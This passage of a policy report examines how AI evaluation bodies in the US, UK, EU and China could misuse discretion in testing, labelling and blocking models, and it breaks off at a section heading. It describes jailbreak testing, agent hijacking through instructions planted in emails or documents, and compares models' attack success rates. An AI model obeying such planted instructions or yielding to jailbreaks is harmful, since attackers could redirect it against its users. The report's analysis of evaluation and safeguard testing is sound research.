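# Preventing political misuse of AI evaluation bodies' judgments

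## What do AI evaluation bodies decide, and what follows from their decisions?

An AI evaluation body is a public agency or an authorized private organization that tests AI models and reports or rules on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first such government bodies in late 2023, when testing was a research service and voluntary for companies. The stakes rose in 2026, when officials in Washington asked one American company to limit a release and forced another to take two models offline, and the European Commission gained the legal power to demand a model's withdrawal from the market.

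Judging a model's risk involves discretion, the freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules and evidence permit. Testers choose which tasks to set and how hard to push the model. Officials choose what score counts as dangerous and what to do about it. These choices are unavoidable, but an official could also use them to retaliate against a company or hide an embarrassing result, and cite safety or national security as the reason.

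### What an evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of what it will do when asked. In a test of hacking ability, for example, testers hand the model software with known flaws, give it the tools a human security researcher would use, and count the flaws it finds and exploits. They compare the score with a threshold that triggers a label or a legal consequence. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with better instructions, more time or further training, so testers put much of their work into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full abilities. A high score may lead them to a dangerous-capability finding, a judgment that the model could materially help cause a defined physical, cyber or loss-of-control harm.

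Other tests check the safeguards a developer builds around a model. Testers try to get the model to answer requests it should refuse, and a trick that works is called a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and the company's own teams did thousands of hours of such testing before Anthropic launched its model Fable 5.

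### The bodies and their powers

The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes, and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also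 examines foreign models for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and represents American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. The mandate includes no power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. The center's separation from politics is not secure either, since staff recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

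The UK AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government created it without legislation, and it has relied on developers' consent to access their models.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had powers since 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, against providers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The office can demand documents under Article 91. It can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access, including to source code. It can require a provider under Article 93 to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can impose fines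 of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice for the AI Office, with the formal powers in reserve (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). But the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and on 11 September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalls "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

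A statutory power can still leave wide discretion. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to act "where necessary and appropriate". The clause on mitigation measures applies only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The clause on the harsher measures of restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition of its own.

Under interim measures in force in China since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilizing people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The measures also require output to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese assessment can therefore include a viewpoint finding, a judgment that depends on the political or social opinion a model's output expresses.

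Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no public power. They work by agreement with developers, who can decide what to show them. Under several proposals, governments would license private evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose assessments would carry official weight.

### Executive Order 14409

The newest American testing scheme puts the decisive judgment outside CAISI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. That announcement began the process that led to the order Trump signed on 2 June, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration.

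*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The officials were the treasury secretary; the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cyber-defense agency. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

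The scheme is voluntary for developers. A participating company can ask whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", organizations that receive a model early so they can strengthen their defenses. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Because that release is limited to partners, the general public may wait longer. The order also says that this part of it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

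In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The director shares the work on the threshold with two other agencies but decides alone which models have crossed it, and can adjust either the threshold or the decision to reach a preferred result. Liu also points out that the order does not publicly define a covered frontier model or give criteria for choosing trusted partners.

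The White House has not published the framework that was supposed to fill in the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized it in August but had not released it by 10 September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the unknowns. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the order sets no deadline for the government's answers and that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation. The government has a good reason to keep a hacking test secret, since a developer could train a model to beat a published test and an attacker could learn from it. The case for withholding the procedure, or the rules on who may become a trusted partner, is much weaker.

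### From a published report to a blocked model

The mildest consequence of a finding is publicity. For example, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave prospective users information about the model but did not require them to do anything.

A developer can also lose government business because of a finding. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of federal purchasing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* concerns USAi, a platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI systems. GSA said CAISI's contribution would include help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks and with hands-on testing in federal workflows. Even without a ban, a purchasing official who sees a poor result can pick another model.

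A more serious consequence is a delayed release. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and told customers the government had asked for this. According to the Center for American Progress, the press reported official approval for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days later.

The most severe consequence is a blocked deployment, and the United States imposed one without a licensing law. On 12 June the government, citing national security authorities, issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that quickly separating foreign nationals from other users would have been nearly impossible for such widely distributed software.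 The restrictions lasted about three weeks, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The two sides described the risk differently. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specifics, that it understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, announcing the end of the controls, cited an evaluation by the department's export-control bureau of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented. Diversion occurs when a controlled product reaches people whom the controls should keep out. The Council on Foreign Relations lists other proposed explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications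 company without White House permission, or that the directive continued an existing dispute between the company and the administration. The public record does not settle which account is right, but it shows that an office with no public testing program can block a model based on a risk judgment that outsiders have not seen.

An advisory label can do harm well before anyone uses such a power. Customers, insurers and investors can seldom repeat a government test, so they tend to accept its result. For example, shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, warned that a weedkiller linked to cancer in rats had contaminated some cranberries from the Pacific Northwest. Flemming did not ban cranberries, but sales collapsed across the country, and the government later compensated growers.

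A label also has more influence when the agencies behind it hold other powers. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and that the framework is therefore voluntary "in name only". That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but OpenAI presented the limited preview as part of its continuing engagement with the government. Whatever its motives were, a developer that depends on the government for export permission and contracts has reason to treat a government request as more than voluntary.

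### What counts as political misuse

Political misuse means using discretion to help or harm a viewpoint, person, party or company for reasons unrelated to the risk under judgment. A finding based on evidence of danger is not misuse, even if it ruins a company. But officials who reach a finding in order to punish can be misusing their discretion even when the finding is correct.

Elected governments may lawfully decide which risks deserve attention, and doing so is different from political misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409 as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. That focus is public and applies to every developer, though critics may find it too narrow. There is more reason to suspect misuse when an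 instruction fits only one company, or when officials issue it after seeing the test results.

Industry capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, often because it relies on them for information and staff. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the unpublished federal framework, while open-source developers mostly have not. This helps the large companies even if no official meant to reward them. It would be political misuse if officials had given them access as a favor.

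Honest error can produce the same outcome as malice. Anthropic, which had the most reason to complain about the June directive, publicly called it a "misunderstanding". The Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of a long history of retaliation, conceded that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders find it hard to tell error from malice because an official with an improper motive will usually offer a pretext.

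Political misuse of an evaluation can take four forms. The examples are invented.

- Punishing a viewpoint: an agency rates a model unsafe because its answers criticize the government's immigration policy.
- Punishing or favoring a company: officials hold one developer's model for the full 30 days and release a rival's, with the same score, after two.
- Suppressing a true finding: testers show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and their superiors shelve the report until after an election.
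- Clearing a dangerous model: a model scores above the threshold, and officials raise the threshold so that a friendly company can launch on time.

An administration could also favor its political allies when choosing trusted partners. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which an administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. The model's test score would play no part in the decision.

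Remedies for these abuses can conflict. A rule that makes adverse findings harder to issue protects companies from punishment, but it also makes a dangerous model easier to clear.

### Davis's three remedies

The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis studied the same difficulty among police officers, prosecutors and parole boards in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Davis held that officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them a choice between courses of action, including doing nothing. The word "effective" extends the definition to choices that the law forbids but nobody can stop. Including inaction matters just as much for AI, since an agency can suppress a finding by never running the test. Because no set of rules can foresee every case, Davis wanted to remove only unnecessary discretion and control the rest, and proposed three ways of doing so.

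Confining discretion means limiting in advance what an evaluation body can decide. Executive Order 14409 does this in part by restricting the benchmarks to cyber capabilities, capping the government's early access at 30 days, and granting no licensing power.

Structuring discretion means controlling how officials choose within those limits. Davis relied mainly on openness (published policies, rules, findings, reasons and precedents), together with fair informal procedures. The order is weak here because its benchmarks are classified, its framework is unpublished, and it provides for sharing results only "as appropriate".

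Checking discretion means letting someone else review the choice, whether a superior, an independent body or a court. The NSA director must consult colleagues, but the order names no outside reviewer and, under its closing provisions, creates no right enforceable against the government. A company would therefore need another legal ground to sue. It would also need to know the government's reasons for its ruling. Davis similarly complained that the US Parole Board gave prisoners no reasons for its decisions on whether to release them, which left a reviewer very little to examine.

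## Where does judgment enter a technical evaluation?

Evaluators make at least ten choices in a technical evaluation: the model, the risk and threat scenario, the test items, the elicitation effort, whether safeguards stay on, the grading rule, the comparison models, the threshold, the wording of the label and the publication date. Competent evaluators can disagree about each of these, so a biased choice seldom looks improper on its own. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates most of these choices because CAISI published its test settings alongside the results. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and run it on their own machines.

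### Choosing what to test

An office with limited staff will reasonably start with models that are new, capable or widely used. But a biased office could test every release from a disfavored company and never test a favored company's models. Evaluators must also choose which copy of a model to test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through a company's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

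A threat scenario specifies who is attacking and with what. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on two hacking scenarios. It first sent 30 single requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It also set ten multi-step tasks that required building working attacks on known browser flaws, without the malicious framing, and the model refused none. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could have praised or condemned the safeguards, depending on which one it was. Some governments' rules, including China's, also treat political content as a risk in itself.

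The wording of individual test items matters too. CAISI gave its 30 requests an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose because many hacking tasks have legitimate uses. A biased evaluator could fill the test with ambiguous requests that a favored model happens to refuse, or let the favored developer see the questions early.

### Running the test

Small differences in how evaluators elicit a model's abilities can change its scores. On three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written for it. CAISI capped how much text a model could read and write during each task. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, budgets and the software that connects the model to its tools.

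For jailbreaks, CAISI tried 30 public techniques and kept the most effective one for each model. This is fair in one sense, since every model faced the same search. But a biased evaluator could spend a week attacking one model and an afternoon on another, and readers could not see the difference in the final score. Putting little effort into the attacks would also help anyone who wanted to clear a dangerous model.

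Evaluators then decide whether the safeguards stay on. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and many also add filters around it. CAISI had the filters switched off for three American models when it measured capability, and left them on when it measured safeguards. Both settings are sensible, because the first shows what the model can do and the second shows what the public can get from it. An evaluator could mislead readers by testing one company's model with filters and a rival's without them. Open-weight models complicate the choice, since a user who runs one privately can remove even the trained refusals.

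### Grading and comparing

CAISI used AI models to grade the answers. One measure counted only responses the grader rated "fully compliant", and another counted the relevant keywords in each response. The two measures can give different results. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a successful jailbreak may produce little help. The biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer could count against a model. A biased grader could also judge one company's borderline answers harshly, though outsiders can check this by having the same answers graded again without the models' names.

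A grader who treats every refusal as a sign of safety can reward censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models assist with information operations, included 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 96 percent of benign requests but only 18 percent of the China-critical ones.

The choice of comparison models can change how a result looks without changing any score. In an early 2025 jailbreak test described by ITPro, DeepSeek's R1 failed every time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 86 percent and OpenAI's o1-preview 26 percent. The other three models are all American, but R1 looks far more vulnerable than o1-preview and only slightly more vulnerable than Llama.

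CAISI also combines many tests into one capability figure, using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American model in mathematics, so a heavier weight there would probably have shortened the lag. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap between the two countries, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one.

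### Setting the threshold, wording the label and choosing the date

A defensible threshold marks the point at which a model materially increases the chance or scale of harm. Evaluators seldom have the data to place it exactly, so an official who has already seen the scores can set it where one company's model passes and another's fails.

The wording of the label leaves just as much room. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". It could truthfully have led with the finding that the model answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. It could also have led with the finding that the model seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. (Hijacking means planting instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, obeys the attacker.)

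Officials also choose when the public learns of a result. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's report is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July. The report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after the date on its cover. The reason may be ordinary, such as routine review, but a delay of a few weeks can mean that a finding comes out after a contract award or an election instead of before it.

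### An invented example: two models and 200 requests

In this invented example, an evaluation body sends the same 200 hazardous requests to two models, A and B. A model passes if it complies with fewer than 10 percent of them.

| Test condition and grading rule | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, full compliance only | 12 (6%) | 16 (8%) | Both pass |
| Safeguards on, partial answers also count | 26 (13%) | 18 (9%) | Only A fails |
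| Under attack, full compliance only | 120 (60%) | 70 (35%) | Both fail |

Each row uses a reasonable method. Counting only full compliance makes sense if an incomplete answer is useless to an attacker, while counting partial answers makes sense if an attacker can piece them together. Testing under attack makes sense if the likely attacker is skilled and persistent. A looks slightly safer than B in the first row and much more dangerous in the last.

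An official who wanted to punish A or B could do so without falsifying an answer. To punish A, the official would choose the second row and could defend the choice as caution. To punish B, the official could keep the first row and lower the threshold to 7 percent, which only B would fail.

The body must also decide how to treat sampling error. If the 200 requests are a random sample of the requests that matter, the 95 percent confidence interval around A's 6 percent runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. A body that required confidence that the true rate was below 10 percent would therefore fail both A and B on the figures in the first row. In the second row, A fails at 13 percent, but the interval starts at about 9 percent, so its true rate could be below 10 percent.

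Real models swap ranks in the same way. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared attacks that used a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 percent of the single-message attacks and 73 percent of the conversational ones succeeded. Against Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower for conversational attacks than for single-message ones. Nova Lite must therefore have been more vulnerable than Gemini to single-message attacks and less vulnerable to conversational ones. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models Cisco tested.

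### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The best-known dispute over such choices concerns a report CAISI published on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to evaluate advanced Chinese models, so the choice of subject was openly a policy decision. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

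Its main results were these:

- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.
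- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

For the last of these, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI later explained its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of Party talking points that a model's answers align with. Ticong's (2025) *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives V3.1's rate as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The gap for this model was about twofold in English and at least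 fourfold in Chinese, so an evaluator could have chosen a milder or harsher headline from the same data.

#### Objections to the comparisons

In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) objected that CAISI had tested DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified with a weak harness, the software that lets a model act on a task. They said the result "undersells" DeepSeek on an important test. CAISI later said that its scores on this benchmark run low, which supports their view that DeepSeek's score was too low. It is less clear that the harness distorted the gap between Chinese and American models, since a weak harness can hold back both. Lambert and Brand also found that CAISI's scores on three knowledge tests were close to those DeepSeek had reported, which would be odd if CAISI had set out to make the model look bad on every test.

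Eric Hartford, who develops models without refusal training, made a broader attack in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, complaining that CAISI had left out Llama, Mistral and other open models, which tend to have fewer safeguards than commercial products. His argument overlooks gpt-oss, an open-weight American model, but it identifies a real weakness in the headline. In the scores that CAISI published in December 2025, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified by 55 percent to 43. Those results support both the claim that the best American model beats DeepSeek and the claim that DeepSeek usually beats the American open-weight model.

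Hartford also objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 China-sensitive questions to R1 and a group of mostly Western models, and R1's answers differed significantly from the rest. No model stood out on 100 sensitive questions about American politics. These results support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models treat China differently, but they do not answer Hartford's objection, because a bias shared by all the Western models would not show up as a difference. R1's difference on the China questions also disappeared in a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service, so even this result depended on which copy was tested.

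#### Objections to the framing

Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, so its data could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general, which includes French and Canadian models. NIST described CAISI as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", which is an awkward role for a body that scores American models against foreign ones.

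Hartford also accused NIST of conflating the risks of using DeepSeek's app with those of running its model. The app sends users' data to servers in China, while people who run the downloaded model need not send data to anyone. CAISI ran downloaded copies, so its tests measured the model's behavior and did not measure data collection. Hartford found no evidence of backdoors or data theft in the report, and called the exercise "a political hit piece disguised as science".

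#### What supports the report

Other researchers also found political control in DeepSeek's models. Three months before CAISI published, China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cited data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release to date. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a "Chinese government alignment" feature inside R1, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can turn up or down.

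CAISI also based its headline security findings on DeepSeek's most secure model, a choice that favored the company. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI explained in the report how it had matched models for the cost comparison and warned that its findings depended on the test configurations.

CAISI's later evaluations count against the charge that it was running a settled campaign. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result that a biased office would have had little reason to publish. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. For V4 Pro, CAISI said it had committed to its tests in advance rather than picking them by their results.

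Neither Hartford nor Lambert and Brand offered evidence that an official had changed a score. The measurements are better supported than Lutnick's description of them. Political influence is clearest in the choice of subject and the wording of the announcement.

### Why rules cannot remove the choices

The science of AI evaluation is too young for a government to end such disputes by writing one fixed test into law. NIST reports that an international network of government testers has published its key practices for measuring AI along with a list of open questions. Cisco cites research showing that many safety benchmarks track a model's general capability more closely than its safety. A legislature that wrote one of those benchmarks into law might penalize or reward the wrong property.

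Threats also change faster than rules. CAISI describes hijacking as a growing risk as companies give agents access to email, websites and code, and it has had to revise its own hijacking tests. In its work on GLM-5.2, none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked the model, so a rule that specified those attacks would have given it a perfect score. But when CAISI used software that invents new attacks for each model, it needed fewer attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the closed American models.

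Developers can also train for a test once they know it. On SWE-bench Verified, whose questions are public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Training on the public questions could explain why the gap is 7 points on the public test and 34 on the private one, although the two benchmarks also measure different skills. But keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from repeating the test, which Hartford also complained about in the 2025 report. Frequently replacing the questions gives officials repeated chances to choose new ones.

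## Can a judgment about a model's opinions pass as a safety finding?

The choices described so far mostly concern how to measure something everyone agrees is dangerous. Officials also decide what counts as a danger, and some governments include the opinions a model expresses. A judgment about those opinions can then be reported as a safety finding and carry the same consequences as a finding about weapons or hacking.

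### China's security assessment

In China, companies required to file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration first assess the service themselves or hire an outside assessor, then submit a report. The assessment method comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025 and keeps the document's main figures (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

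Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight of them come under violations of "socialist core values":

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
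- spreading false and harmful information
- any other content that laws and regulations prohibit

Nine more risks cover discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and bad answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The company builds its own banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly. The minimum figures are these:

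| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

In the first test, people grade one sample of answers and software grades another. The question bank for this test needs at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks listed above. The bank of questions that a model should answer includes some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore cannot pass by making a model silent about politics, and the first test penalizes a model that discusses these subjects in the wrong terms.

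The scoring also mixes opinion with physical danger. An answer that harms the national image and an answer that promotes terrorism each count as one failure. If the eight risks made up a fifth of the sample, which is their minimum share of a 2,000-question bank, a model that failed every question about them would score at most 80 percent and fail the assessment. Neither list of 31 risks mentions help with malware or biological weapons. In a separate passage, TC260 told companies to pay attention to those dangers but set no number of questions or pass rate. A model could satisfy all three tests in the table without anyone checking whether it could help make a weapon.

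These figures are precise, but their legal force is less certain. China's interim measures require an assessment, while the 2025 document is a recommended standard. It keeps the 90 percent rule in its main text but puts the risk list, the question banks and the refusal rates in appendices marked "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so hard. But loose enforcement also gives officials discretion. A phrase such as "harming the national image" is broad enough for a reviewer to accept one company's answers and reject similar answers from another.

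### The American purchasing rules

The United States government has pursued political neutrality in AI mainly through its own purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

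This rule applies only to federal purchasing. A company that ignores it can lose federal contracts and may have to pay for removing its model from government systems, but it can sell the same model to everyone else. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. It also lets a company satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions it gives the model, or similar documents.

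*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to include terms on the two principles in every new contract for a language model. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Agencies must at least request the model's usage policy, its technical summary, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also request the results of the company's own bias tests, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

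The memo is milder than the order's title. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the word "woke" appears only where the memo names the order, and that the text reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo on the legal site Lawfare for letting companies evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation makes it harder for an official to invent a violation, but companies can also use it to hide real bias.

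The memo does not apply when agencies develop testing standards for general use, so the purchasing rules do not require the Commerce Department's testing center to add ideology to its ordinary evaluations. The memo also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there. The Pentagon has since gone further in its own purchasing. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 that calls compliance mandatory and provides template contract language that each military department can adapt.

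GSA's standard contract clause links ideology and safety much more closely. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March 2026 draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma and required only commercial efforts toward neutrality. The June draft removed the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" neutrality. It also let the government run unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks. Officials had to reveal the benchmarks only if they used a finding of bias against the contractor. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the June draft.

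The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA dropped most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and now requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. But the government may still test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A formal rulemaking must follow, so the wording may change again, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

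Safety and ideology are now listed together as grounds for testing, and either can lead to the same consequence. An official could announce that a model had failed a government assessment, and outsiders would not know whether it had failed on safety or ideology. CAISI's agreement to help GSA with benchmarks adds to the risk of confusion, because a company's other customers might assume that any test with CAISI's name on it was about security.

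### The charge that safety work was censorship

American conservatives made a similar accusation against the Biden administration. In December 2024 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the administration of using AI policy to suppress speech. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security".

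The charge has some basis in NIST's general guidance. NIST's voluntary 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI lists 12 categories, including "information integrity", which includes misinformation, and "harmful bias". A developer who followed the guide might well have restricted some lawful political claims. The institute's published tests of individual models give the charge much less support. The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 for abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards. They did not report scores for either model's political opinions.

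The new administration then changed which content NIST should focus on. Wired reported in March 2025 that a revised agreement for the institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and had made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk management framework. The framework is voluntary and the agreement binds only the partners who sign it, so neither change prohibited any company from releasing a model. But NIST would still be judging political content if it studied ideological bias instead of misinformation.

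The Action Plan also told CAISI to look for Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. In a report on security, CAISI counted the Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers. That count is a finding about viewpoint. It can be useful to a buyer, but it is a different kind of result from the hijacking and jailbreak rates published beside it.

### Europe's broad risks and Britain's exclusion

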